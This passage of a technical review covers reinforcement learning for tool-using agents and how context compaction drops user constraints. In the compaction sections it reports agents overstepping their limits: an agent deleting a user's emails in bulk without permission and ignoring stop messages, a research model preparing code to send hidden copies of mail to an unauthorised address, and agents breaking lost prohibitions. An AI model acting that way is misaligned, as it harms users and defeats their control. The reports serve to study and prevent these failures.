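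In a run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on maths problems rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often as before, so the negative credit didn't simply teach it to avoid them. But fewer of its calls ran successfully, possibly because an update that lowers the probability of a correct token has to raise the probability of others, and in the middle of a JSON call most of the alternatives are errors.

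The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* has three parts. If the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, the program adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average to zero. In the example, it adds 0.18, which leaves the gap between the success and the failure unchanged. The program also compares rollouts that used a tool with rollouts that answered directly, and encourages whichever did better. Finally, it keeps correct calls from earlier successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them, much like interleaved SFT but with the model's own examples. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Tool calls also ran successfully more often as training went on.

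### Training on text the model did not see

Training often evaluates tokens in a different context from the one in which the model wrote them, contrary to what all these accounts assume. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents commonly work from a shortened or summarised history, while the trainer joins all the turns and recomputes the token probabilities from the full text.

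Suppose the program has compacted 30 turns of the database agent's run, and the model writes its next query after reading the summary. One token of the query had a probability of 0.6 given the summary but has a probability of 0.2 given the full history. The importance ratio is then 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, when it should be 1 because training has not yet changed the model. The trainer treats a difference between the two contexts as a change in the model, and the error tends to grow in later turns as the summary leaves out more.

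Li and colleagues avoid this by storing the exact context the model read on each turn and reusing it in training. Their method, RTPO, also compares alternative replies from the same point in a run and trains the last turn first. It beat methods that assign credit to whole rollouts by 21.5% and methods that assign credit to turns by 10.8%, but these gains come from the whole method, so the share due to reusing the stored context is unknown.

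The text can also stay the same while its tokens change. Many agent programs exchange ordinary text with the model, and the trainer later converts that text back into tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". When the program sends the conversation back for the next turn, the tokeniser (the code that splits text into tokens) produces "hav" and "ing" instead. The trainer then adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose.

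There are more opportunities for such changes in tool calls than in ordinary words, because the parser turns the text of a call into a data object and the program later writes the object out again, perhaps with different spacing. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the vLLM project, which develops software for running language models, warns that a parser can also silently repair broken calls, hiding them from the trainer so that training can't discourage them.

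How much damage this does is uncertain. *AT²PO* (2026) traced unstable training of an agent based on Qwen3-4B mainly to such changes, and fixed that part of the problem by keeping the model's original tokens. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured the effect on a single update by splitting about one token in 25 into two without changing the text. This moved the update 0.56 times as far as replacing the whole batch of rollouts. The shifts also tended to point the same way from batch to batch, so they wouldn't fully average out.

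Such splits are much rarer in practice. When Dong and Qin converted ordinary rollouts to text and back, up to 5.2% of rollouts changed, but at most 0.08% of tokens did. Even with a tenth of the tokens split, the effect on final accuracy was too small to establish over 18 pairs of training runs. However, their tasks were arithmetic and school maths problems without tools, parsers or several turns, so the low figure covers only changes like the "having" example. Rewritten calls and altered message formats may affect agents more.

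Hao and colleagues think their Qwen3 model collapsed after SFT mainly because the message format changed between SFT and RL. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. To switch this off during RL, they put an empty block before each action, but their SFT examples contained no such block, so the model had to write calls in a different context from the one it had learned. A Hugging Face article, *Agentic RL: Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), found a related problem in Qwen3's standard message format, which deletes an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows it. Of the 19 model families tested, Qwen3 was the only one in which adding a tool result changed the earlier text.

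The usual solution is to save the tokens as the model produces them and never convert them back from text. This doesn't help when the program rewrites the history, as in compaction. The Hugging Face article recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what the model wrote afterward, which can exclude most of a long run from training.

He and colleagues keep more of the data by splitting a rollout into separate training samples wherever its tokens stop matching. In their coding experiments, only 36% of rollouts remained whole, and each rollout produced 2.4 samples on average. Splitting can distort the advantages. If a successful rollout with reward 1 splits into three samples and a failed one with reward 0 stays whole, the average reward is 1/2 when counted by rollout but 3/4 when counted by sample. Counting by sample puts the failure further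 below the average only because token mismatches split the successful rollout. He and colleagues therefore recommend counting by rollout.

### Four causes of policy drift

Pu and colleagues bring several of these problems together under the name policy drift, by which they mean that the model producing the rollouts moves away from the one that the update assumes. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. Their version of RL had a safeguard against each of four causes of drift. To measure what each was worth, they retrained the model with one safeguard removed and compared it with the full method, which completed 79.5% of the test tasks:

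| Cause of drift | Safeguard | Loss without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model trains again and again on rollouts from an older version of itself | One update per batch | 17.4 |
| The model repeats what has worked and stops exploring | A KL penalty | 7.0 |
| Averaging within each rollout first gives the tokens of long rollouts less weight | Equal weight for every token | 5.4 |
| Partial credit pulls the model towards an imperfect substitute for the goal | A reward only for complete success | 1.8 |

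The largest loss came from making two updates per batch instead of one. With a single update, the importance ratio is always 1, so the explosions that Xue and colleagues describe can't start. Hao and colleagues split each batch of 60 into batches of 20, which implies three updates and may be part of why their models collapsed. They used the same KL penalty weight as Pu and colleagues, 0.0001, so a penalty of that size doesn't prevent collapse by itself. However, the two studies used very different models and tasks, and Pu and colleagues ran each variant only once.

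Old rollouts can enter training even without deliberate reuse. Li and colleagues note that when many rollouts run in parallel, the short ones finish first and update the model while the long ones are still in progress. When a long rollout finishes, it therefore comes from an older version of the model than the one being trained. The usual limit on importance ratios checks each token separately and can miss the total change. If each token in a 100-token sequence has a ratio of 1.05, every token is within a 20% limit, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

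Runs with and without the KL penalty learned at nearly the same rate until about step 70 of 90. Then the model without the penalty became almost deterministic and stopped improving, as in the Echo Trap. By that point it had mastered most of its 90 training tasks, and few groups still contained both successes and failures.

On the third cause, Pu and colleagues got better results by giving every token equal weight, while *When Credit Turns Against Tools* found that this lets long failed rollouts cause tool calls to be penalized. Both findings can be right because the effect depends on what the long rollouts contain. Giving them more weight teaches the agent to recover if they are mostly hard tasks that it finished after correcting its mistakes, but teaches it that calling tools leads to failure if they are mostly failed retries. A developer can check which applies by comparing the lengths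 of successful and failed rollouts.

### Forgetting or a bad habit

Format collapse can be a bad habit limited to certain prompts, even though it looks like weight-level forgetting because the model could write valid calls before training and can't afterwards. During RL, Hao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model learned to open a call and end the turn on one kind of prompt, but it kept nearly all of its ability in ACEBench's format. The habit earned no reward and was a by-product of updates that changed the most common tokens along with everything else.

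The SFT model is harder to classify. Its 0% score in ACEBench's format could mean that it had lost the ability to follow a new format, or that it wrote sensible calls with the wrong tags. Constrained decoding, which forces the model to use the required syntax, could help separate the two. If the tool and arguments are then right, the model can still choose them and only its formatting needs correcting. If the arguments are wrong, and the untrained model gets them right under the same constraint, training has damaged that skill. The same test would work on a collapsed model in its usual format. It would also extend the evidence beyond the single model for which Hao and colleagues compared formats.

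## Format rewards, penalties and stopping rules

Hao and colleagues kept their models from collapsing by interleaving RL with SFT, which needs a supply of correct examples. Many developers use a method that doesn't need these examples. They check the format of every output during training and respond to errors by lowering the reward, ending the rollout or leaving part of it out of the update. These measures teach the model different things, and some training runs have collapsed despite using one of them.

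### Strict and relaxed validators

A format validator is a function that returns 1 if an output has the required structure and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, used two of them to train agents that shop on a simulated website and do household tasks in a text-based world. Each output must contain a block of reasoning and then a block with an action. The strict validator requires exactly one opening and one closing tag for each block, and no characters from another language. The relaxed validator requires only an action block somewhere in the output.

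If an output passes the strict check, the program carries out the action. If it passes only the relaxed check, the program still carries out the action but subtracts 0.1 from the final reward. If it fails both, the program also subtracts 0.1 and has no action to carry out. The relaxed check lets the run continue after a format error, but the error still lowers the reward, unlike with the silent repairs that *Arctic-SWE* found in some frameworks.

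A strict validator for the database agent might allow only a single JSON object, while a relaxed one might also allow a sentence before it. Both would reject the call with the missing brace but accept the call that dropped the payments index.

A validator can also ban behaviour that has little to do with format. *DualSQL* counts it as a violation if the agent calls a tool twice with the same arguments, or if more than half of a turn is text after the final answer. The ban on repeated calls makes sense there because the agents can only read the database, so a second identical call returns nothing new. The agent that frees disk space changes its database, so it has good reason to run the same query again after dropping an index.

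The penalty alone doesn't prevent collapse. All the RL methods that Wang and colleagues compared used it, and all started from a model already trained with SFT on its own high-scoring rollouts. Even so, success rates under the competing methods dropped in some runs while the KL divergence and the gradients exploded. Without the initial SFT, Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded on 61.3% of shopping tasks instead of 81.6%.

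### Bonuses and penalties

In the simplest case, giving well-formed rollouts a bonus is equivalent to penalizing malformed ones, because advantages depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every well-formed rollout widens the gap by the same amount as subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every malformed one. The two methods differ once a training recipe attaches conditions to the bonus or penalty.

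In *DualSQL*, a rollout in the correct format gets a reward of at least 0.1 even if its answer is wrong, so the model can learn something from tasks it can't solve yet. If four rollouts all give wrong answers but two are well formed, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Leave-one-out would give advantages of +0.07 and −0.07, but *DualSQL* uses GRPO, which scales the advantages to +1 and −1, as if two rollouts had solved the task and two had failed. On hard tasks, the model can therefore get full reinforcement for well-formed wrong answers.

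Two other recipes avoid this. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained web research agents and gave a format bonus only if the answer shared some words with the correct one. In *OpenSearch-VL*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. They multiply the reward for correct answers and sensible searches by the share of steps in the correct format. A rollout with one faulty step in ten keeps 90% of its reward, while a rollout with no correct answer or sensible searches gets nothing, even if every step is correctly formatted.

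A bonus for correct format may also be redundant. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small reward to rollouts that ended with a wrong answer in the correct format, and it had almost no effect on performance. In their setup, any format error already ended the rollout with a reward of zero, so the agent lost any reward it could have got by continuing.

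### Three collapses in one training run

Zhang and colleagues tried several of these measures one after another on a run that kept collapsing. They were training Qwen3.5-27B on software repair, terminal work and office tasks involving email and calendars. A language model helped grade the office tasks, and any score of 0.70 or more became a reward of 1. A rollout could therefore lose 30% of its marks for sloppy tool use and still get the full reward.

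At step 93, one office rollout received a reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected 90 outputs over 144 turns. By step 95, the parser was rejecting outputs in all 256 office rollouts and on 94.3% of their turns. A single rollout can't have caused that in two steps, but it shows that rollouts could be rewarded despite many rejected outputs, probably well before step 93. Whenever such a rollout scored above the others in its group, the update reinforced its rejected calls along with the rest.

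Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier saved version of the model three times, adding a new measure each time and keeping the old ones:

| Restarted from | New measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | 0.1 off the reward for each format error, with a floor at zero | Training deteriorated again at step 146 |
| Step 130 | Limits cut from 128K to 64K tokens and from 150 to 50 turns | Collapse at step 187 |
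| Step 170 | The first malformed call ends the rollout with zero reward | Stable through step 270 |

They also changed the grading so that only successful tool calls counted towards completing a task.

The penalty in the first repair works like this:

reward = the larger of 0 and (task reward − 0.1 × number of format errors)

A successful rollout with three errors receives a reward of 0.7, and one with ten receives 0. The rollout with 90 rejections would have received 0 instead of 1.0. But the penalty has no effect on failed rollouts whose reward is already zero, or on errors after the tenth in a successful rollout. Partial credit reduces this problem a little. Office tasks that scored below 0.70 kept their score as the reward, so the penalty could still lower the reward of many failed rollouts.

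The penalty can also leave broken calls with a positive advantage. Suppose only one of eight rollouts succeeds, and its three errors reduce its reward to 0.7. Its leave-one-out advantage is 0.7 − 0 = +0.7, so the update makes all its calls more likely, including the three broken ones. If the other seven rollouts had succeeded without errors, its advantage would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the broken calls would become less likely. The penalty discourages errors on tasks the model can do cleanly, but only weakens the reinforcement of errors on tasks it seldom solves.

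Ending the rollout with zero reward closes this loophole. Rewards never go below zero, so a rollout with a malformed call can't score above the average of the others, and the update never reinforces any of its tokens. However, the correct calls before the error also receive the rollout's negative advantage.

This is a good argument for the third repair, but we can't tell from this run which measure worked. The last version used all of them at once and started from a different model than the earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the number of simultaneous office tasks from seven to four, apparently at the same restart. Chance matters too: the first restart lasted 76 steps and the second 57, so 100 stable steps is an improvement but doesn't rule out a later collapse. Separating the effects would take several restarts from step 170, some with a single measure and some with none.

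The format errors may also have had a cause that none of the repairs addressed. The 256 office rollouts at step 95 are exactly one batch, which suggests that training was alternating between task types. In the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues compared alternating batches with mixed ones. With alternating batches, the office reward fell to zero at step 25 and tool calls failed, while training with mixed batches stayed stable. They suspect that several updates in a row on other tasks changed how the model used tools, so that its older office rollouts no longer matched its current behavior. The rules for that stage already ended office rollouts at the first malformed call, though they deducted only 0.1 rather than the whole reward, so a stopping rule of that kind evidently doesn't prevent every collapse.

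### Stopping the rollout or letting the agent repair its call

Developers disagree about whether to end a rollout at a format error or return the error message to the agent. Zeng and colleagues first returned the message. If the JSON in a tool call was invalid, the agent saw the parser's error, such as a missing comma at a certain position, and could try again. This worked reasonably well with Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B often collapsed after about 40 training steps and wrote so many malformed calls that the training crashed. Zeng and colleagues then switched to ending the rollout at the first invalid call and giving a negative reward.

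This is a practical observation, not a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model still failed to correct its calls when the parser returned messages identifying the errors, so the observation does not show that larger models can generally handle error messages safely. The reward may matter more than model size. *DualSQL* warns that if a rollout can continue after an error and still earn the full reward, training risks reinforcing the error.

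Stopping a run at a format error deprives the agent of practice in recovering from it. With a stopping rule, the database agent's run would have ended at the missing brace, and training could not have rewarded the valid call that followed the error message. Yet agents in use do receive such messages, and *DualSQL* itself returns them at test time.

Wan and colleagues tested letting an agent continue after errors, both in training and at test time. They trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rollouts that ended at any error. At test time, the program tried to repair broken JSON automatically. If that failed, or if the error was of another kind, it returned an error message and let the agent continue. The average score rose from 69.9% to 71.1%, about 14 more correct answers on 1,176 questions. Handling errors the same way during training brought no meaningful improvement. The agent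 may have been able to use error messages without practicing this in RL, but an unknown part of the gain came from the automatic repairs, which require no skill from the agent.

Most of this evidence comes from short runs, in which recovery matters least. Wan and colleagues allowed at most ten turns, and the larger *DualSQL* model averaged fewer than two tool calls in each of its two stages. Zhang and colleagues describe their stopping rule only for office tasks. A later model finished those in about eight steps but took 60 to 110 steps on coding tasks. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a format error on each turn, a stopping rule cuts short about 5% of five-turn rollouts and about 40% of fifty-turn rollouts. A stopping rule therefore suits a model that already makes few errors, which is one reason to begin with SFT.

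Stopping also makes every additional tool call risky, so it may push the agent to finish early or avoid using tools. *DualSQL* adds 0.1 to the reward of correct rollouts that use a tool, to keep the model from answering in a single turn.

Chen and colleagues compromise by ending a rollout only after three tool errors in a row, so the agent can still recover from one or two. This rule would have saved the database agent's run and stopped a long series of identical mistakes after the third.

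### Which tokens to leave out of the update

The early turns of a rollout may be good even if it later breaks down. Masking protects them by leaving chosen tokens out of the update. *DualSQL* and Chen et al. mask opposite parts of the rollout.

If a rollout ends with a format error, *DualSQL* masks all the earlier turns and trains only on the faulty one. The update makes the malformed output less likely and doesn't affect the reasoning that came before it.

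Chen and colleagues mask everything from the first of the three consecutive errors onwards and train only on the earlier turns. If the rollout scored above its group's average, the update reinforces those turns. If it scored below, they set the advantage to zero, so later errors never make the earlier turns less likely. The update doesn't directly discourage the three errors either, so the training signal against bad calls has to come from rollouts with one or two isolated errors, which lose part of their reward.

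The evidence for *DualSQL*'s masking is indirect because the experiment added strict checks, stopping and masking together. A model trained without any of these guardrails collapsed before it had finished improving, while a model with all of them kept improving. Both runs corrected for differences between the model that generated the rollouts and the model in training, so this correction alone wasn't enough to prevent collapse.

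Chen and colleagues did compare different treatments of broken rollouts. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read images, and averaged its scores over three benchmarks:

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 64.6 |
| RL on all rollouts in full | 67.6 |
| RL without the broken rollouts | 67.7 |
| RL without the tokens from the breakdown onwards | 69.1 |
| The same, with negative advantages of broken rollouts set to zero | 71.8 |

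The size of the last gain, four points over discarding broken rollouts, is puzzling. In 10,000 groups that Chen and colleagues examined, the vast majority of broken rollouts scored below average. The method set the advantage of these rollouts to zero, which removes them from the update just as discarding does. The gain must therefore come from the few broken rollouts that scored above average, or from another difference between the methods, such as whether broken rollouts still count towards the group average.

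That choice affects every other rollout in the group. Suppose three of four database rollouts succeed and the server crashes during the fourth. If the crash counts as a reward of zero, each success is compared with an average of 2/3 for the other three rollouts and gets an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, even though it did no better than the other successes. Zhang and colleagues leave crashed rollouts out of both the average and the update, so the three successes each get an advantage of zero.

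When an agent runs out of turns or tokens, its own behaviour may be to blame. Zhang and colleagues give such rollouts zero reward on office tasks and 80% of the reward they earned on other tasks, then train on them as usual. In Zeng and colleagues' work, 10–15% of rollouts ended this way. They give these rollouts a negative reward that counts in the group average, but mask all their tokens. The negative reward makes finished rollouts look better by comparison, while the masking prevents unfinished ones from directly affecting the model.

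### Forcing valid syntax

Constrained decoding prevents format errors by blocking the tokens that would cause them. The model computes a score for every possible next token and uses an exponential formula to turn the scores into probabilities. If the decoding program sets a token's score to minus infinity, its probability becomes zero and the model can't choose it.

Wang and colleagues use a narrow form of this. When the model's uncertainty stops changing as it reasons, or the reasoning reaches its limit of 450 tokens, the program forces the model to end the reasoning block by setting the closing tag's score to plus infinity and all other scores to minus infinity. It then inserts a line break and the tag that opens the action block. Responses are limited to 500 tokens, so the 450-token limit leaves some room for an action. The model still has to write the action and close the block, so it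 can still make errors that incur the format penalty.

To guarantee valid JSON, the program has to work out at each step which tokens could continue a valid call, and block the rest. Suppose the database agent has written everything except the last brace, and gives a probability of 0.7 to ending its turn, 0.2 to the brace and 0.1 to a space. The program blocks ending the turn because that would leave the JSON incomplete. The probability of the brace then rises to 0.67 and that of the space to 0.33.

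Even constraining the output to a strict format doesn't guarantee a usable call. The output can reach its token limit before the last brace, and a valid call can still contain a harmful query, sometimes because of the constraint itself. Suppose the only unused indexes left are in the payments schema. The agent should stop or ask the user what to do, but if the format allows only `run_sql` calls, the program blocks every token that would begin such a reply. The model has to write some query, and because the whole context is about dropping indexes, it may drop one in the payments schema. A strict format needs a valid way to decline, such as a second tool that ends the run or sends a question to the user.

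A constraint used during training can also hide an error the model would otherwise make. The model in the example still gives a probability of 0.7 to ending its turn too early, but its outputs contain no error to penalize. If the deployed system has no constraint, the error returns. The trainer also needs a record of which tokens the program blocked. The agent chose the brace with a probability of 0.67, but a trainer that ignores the constraint computes 0.2. The same kind of mismatch occurs when the trainer recomputes probabilities from a history that was never in the agent's input.

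## Reminders, pinned instructions and context summaries

Rewards, stopping rules and masking work by changing a model's weights, so an operator who uses a finished model can't apply them. The operator does control the text the model reads. The program that runs the agent can keep a rule verbatim when the context is summarized, insert it when it applies, or repeat it at intervals. Keeping the rule's text in the context prevents instruction loss but not behavioural drift, so a remedy for drift also has to change where or when the rule appears.

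### How a summary loses a rule

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe how most agent programs compact the context. When the number of tokens in use reaches a limit, typically 90–95% of the window, the program asks the model to summarise its work so far. It then discards the history and starts a new context from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. At the next compaction, the model summarises the previous summary along with the work done since.

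A ban on the payments schema would survive this if it stood in the system prompt. Suppose instead that the user gave it in the first message, and that after 60 turns the model writes:

```
Goal: free disk space by removing unused indexes.
Done: dropped reports.old_totals_idx.
Found: payments.refund_date_idx is also unused.
Next: drop the remaining unused indexes.
```

The facts in the summary are all correct, but it omits the ban, and the agent violates the ban in its next step. If the summary had left out the second index, the agent could have found it by querying the database, but the database doesn't record the ban. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task. An agent can continue without the rule, though not correctly, which may be why the summary omits it.

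They counted such losses on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a command-line program without its source code. The first message sets three rules: agents must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Although the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, the model can no longer copy it into later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference may explain some of the rise over time, if the runs with the most summaries came mainly from the GPT models.

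An operator who watches only task scores could miss the loss. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, scores were similar whether the program compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues attribute this similarity to the agents' ability to reread their files after each compaction.

In 44 real coding sessions, users had set 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the instructions to leave something alone, which would include the payments ban.

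### Email deleted without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, described such an incident in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced and Fortune (2026) reported. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to end the process.

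Compaction is Yue's own explanation. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages, unless the program hadn't yet passed them to the model.

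In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the failure with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the program compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. It then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from 75 summaries, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the rule (8%). The scripted message may explain part of the change, because it came only after compaction and an agent could take "continue" as permission.

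Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one published session, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam. A restated rule conflicts with that task, so repeating the rule may not be enough if the summary has also changed the goal.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived compaction. In the real coding sessions 81% survived, but the models and types of constraint were different. The construction of the chat histories may also have mattered, because each joined about 128 separate conversations and a summariser could reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first one had expired. But survival was also low for constraints from real software issues, in coding runs that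 had not been joined together, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Users can prevent some of the loss of constraints in summaries. With one summariser, marking a constraint as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Summarising shorter histories helped more. In one set of agent runs, about 90% of constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether the missing text causes the violations. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, did routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, they broke no rules in 189 runs. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received one. Chen also edited GLM-5.1's summaries by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs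 when the summary left it out and in none when the same summary included it. Similarly, agents in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when compaction removed the constraints and in none when it kept them.

Chen used unusually short summaries, so the 30% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. As the summaries' word limit rose from 15 to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. The choice of summariser also mattered, with GLM-5.1 breaking rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used a DeepSeek model's. Switching summarisers can also reduce task performance. Salle and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its summaries.

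Even an accurate summary doesn't guarantee that the agent stays on task. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI published in November 2026. During training, an internal research model had to write a document about health and fitness. After a compaction, the summary still described that task correctly, but the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then prepared code to send hidden copies of outgoing mail to an unauthorised address, but the code never ran. Pinning the original request would hardly have helped, since it was still there.

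### Pinned rules and separate instruction stores

A program can delay the summary by removing less important text first. OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, replaces older tool results with short references when the context reaches 80% of its limit, prunes more of them at 85% and 90%, and asks for a summary only at 99%. The early stages don't change the user's messages, so they can't remove a rule given in one. Bui reports that the method cuts the peak space that tool results take up by about 54%.

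Before summarising, OpenDev also saves the full history to a file and tells the agent where to find it. Bui calls compaction effectively lossless for this reason. But an agent whose summary leaves out a prohibition may not know that anything is missing, and so may have no reason to open the file. Salle and colleagues found that saving the history this way didn't improve task scores, but they didn't test whether it preserved more rules.

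Pinning is a more direct method, in which the program keeps a rule word for word outside the history and puts it back after every compaction. In Chen's tests, a pinned rule of about 47 tokens reduced violations from 30% to zero. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the history. Pinning solves instruction loss for rules that fit in a sentence or two, but Chen's runs were too short to show whether a pinned rule still influences the agent a hundred turns later.

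Wang and colleagues used a second, 9-billion-parameter model to decide what to pin. It reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint into a list, which the program adds to each summary. The list kept 90–95% of constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. However, the compliance test offered only two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

Hong and colleagues keep instructions in a separate store for a different reason. Their method, role-aware heuristic episodic attention (REA), shortens the context on every turn by selecting the old exchanges that resemble the current question. A request about payments indexes might bring back earlier exchanges about indexes, but a rule such as "answer in JSON" resembles none of the questions it governs. REA therefore handles the two separately:

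1. A small classifier decides whether each new user message is a lasting instruction. If so, the program adds it to a block of text at the start of every later context.
2. The program compares the new question with each earlier reply. It includes the most similar exchanges in full, shows moderately similar ones with the reply compressed into a few vectors, and leaves out the rest.

The compression step requires training small additions to the model's weights, but a program could use the instruction store without it.

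With Mistral-7B, REA raised the average score on conversations of more than 60 turns from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10, while response time fell from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds. On two-turn conversations it made almost no difference to the score. Hong and colleagues also measured how well the model followed standing instructions:

| What the model reads | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Full history | 5.76 |
| Compressed replies | 7.37 |
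| Compressed replies, selected by similarity | 1.95 |
| The same, with the instruction store | 8.18 |

The increase from 1.95 to 8.18 mostly shows that the store preserves instructions that the selection step would otherwise discard. Compressing the replies raised the score to 7.37 without any store. The full method thus addresses instruction loss directly and probably also reduces drift, because it leaves less text between the rule and the reply. The tests covered only chat models of up to 7 billion parameters.

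The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test, it missed 11% of lasting instructions, and 38% of the messages it flagged were something else. Hong and colleagues simulated a false alarm by adding an ordinary message to the store, which did little harm and gave a score of about 7.7. Leaving out all the real instructions lowered the score to about 2.

### Reminders just before a decision

Pinning and instruction stores place a rule at a fixed point in the context, which may be far from the decision it should affect. OpenDev instead adds short reminders at the end of the context. Bui introduced them after finding that agents neglected their system prompt in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. For example, an agent told to run tests after every edit would do so at first and then stop.

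After each tool result, the program checks for eight events:

- a tool call failed and the agent didn't retry it;
- the agent has read files five or more times in a row;
- it has repeated a request that the user refused;
- it wants to finish with items left on its to-do list;
- it is still working after completing the list;
- the user approved a plan but the agent hasn't started on it;
- it hasn't used the results from a helper agent;
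- it has ended with an empty message.

If one of these occurs, the program picks a reminder template, fills in details such as the unfinished items, and adds the reminder to the end of the context just before the next model call. Other templates ask the model to try again after faulty JSON, so the same mechanism can respond to format errors.

The program limits how many times each type of reminder can appear. It mentions unfinished items at most twice, suggests a way to recover from an error at most three times, and gives several other reminders only once. Without these limits, some agents got stuck responding to the reminders in a loop. If the agent still doesn't comply after the last reminder, the program accepts its decision.

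Bui found that agents followed reminders more often when the program sent them as user messages instead of system messages, and suggests that a model treats a new user message as something it has to answer. Bui gives no compliance rates for this comparison or for reminders in general, so both claims rest on experience with one product. The description is also inconsistent, because in a later passage the program sends error-recovery advice as system messages.

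These reminders mainly address drift, because they repeat instructions that are still in the context. They could also restore a lost instruction, since the program stores their text separately. State anchoring, which Zhu and Yuan tested, also restates rules from a separate record, but on every turn rather than only after an event.

### Notes that arrive when they apply

OpenDev's eight events cover common mistakes by coding agents, and none would trigger a reminder of the ban on the payments schema. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, proposes a more general system in which each stored note has its own trigger. The trigger can be a file the agent touches, a named piece of code, a similar topic, an event such as a compaction, or a time. The database agent's operator could store the payments ban with two triggers, a compaction and any query that mentions the schema.

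The program checks the triggers because agents rarely look things up themselves. In Saha's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 added a feature to a large software project. The memory store held four relevant notes, and the agent had tools to read them and instructions for using them. The agent never called the memory tools in 114 turns. In two runs where the program delivered notes automatically, one note arrived when the agent first touched the file it concerned, and no note appeared at the wrong time. Those runs took 95 and 102 turns.

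This is weak evidence that the notes improved the work. Only one run tested whether an agent would choose to use a filled store, and that agent completed the task without it. The run does show that an agent may ignore a store even when its contents are relevant, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on the agent to check its rules.

Saha then tested whether facts survive many compactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts in a file, the program deleted the file, and the model worked through a long code audit. In the run without a store, all ten facts were missing from the first summary and from 106 of the 108 summaries overall. In the run with a store, 85 of the summaries contained none of the facts, but the program delivered all ten after each of the 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens each time.

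The store protected only what Saha had put in it. The agent lost track of the audit itself and invented a "Phase 52", although the job had sixteen audit phases. Both agents also used shell commands, which the instructions for every phase banned. The ban wasn't in the store, and several compactions could occur within one phase, so the ban may often have been missing from the agents' context. The experiment therefore shows that a program can deliver facts reliably, but it doesn't test whether an agent obeys a rule delivered the same way.

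### What repetition costs

Suppose the database agent runs for 200 turns and the program inserts a 50-token reminder of the payments ban. A reminder every turn adds 50 × 200 = 10,000 tokens of new text, and a reminder every tenth turn adds 1,000. Repeating a 3,000-token system prompt instead would add 600,000 tokens if done every turn, or 60,000 if done every tenth turn.

The agent also processes old text again on every later turn. In a 200-turn run, a reminder inserted on turn t enters the model's input 201 − t times if it stays in the context. One 50-token reminder per turn therefore adds 50 × (200 + 199 + … + 1) = 50 × 20,100, or about a million input tokens over the run.

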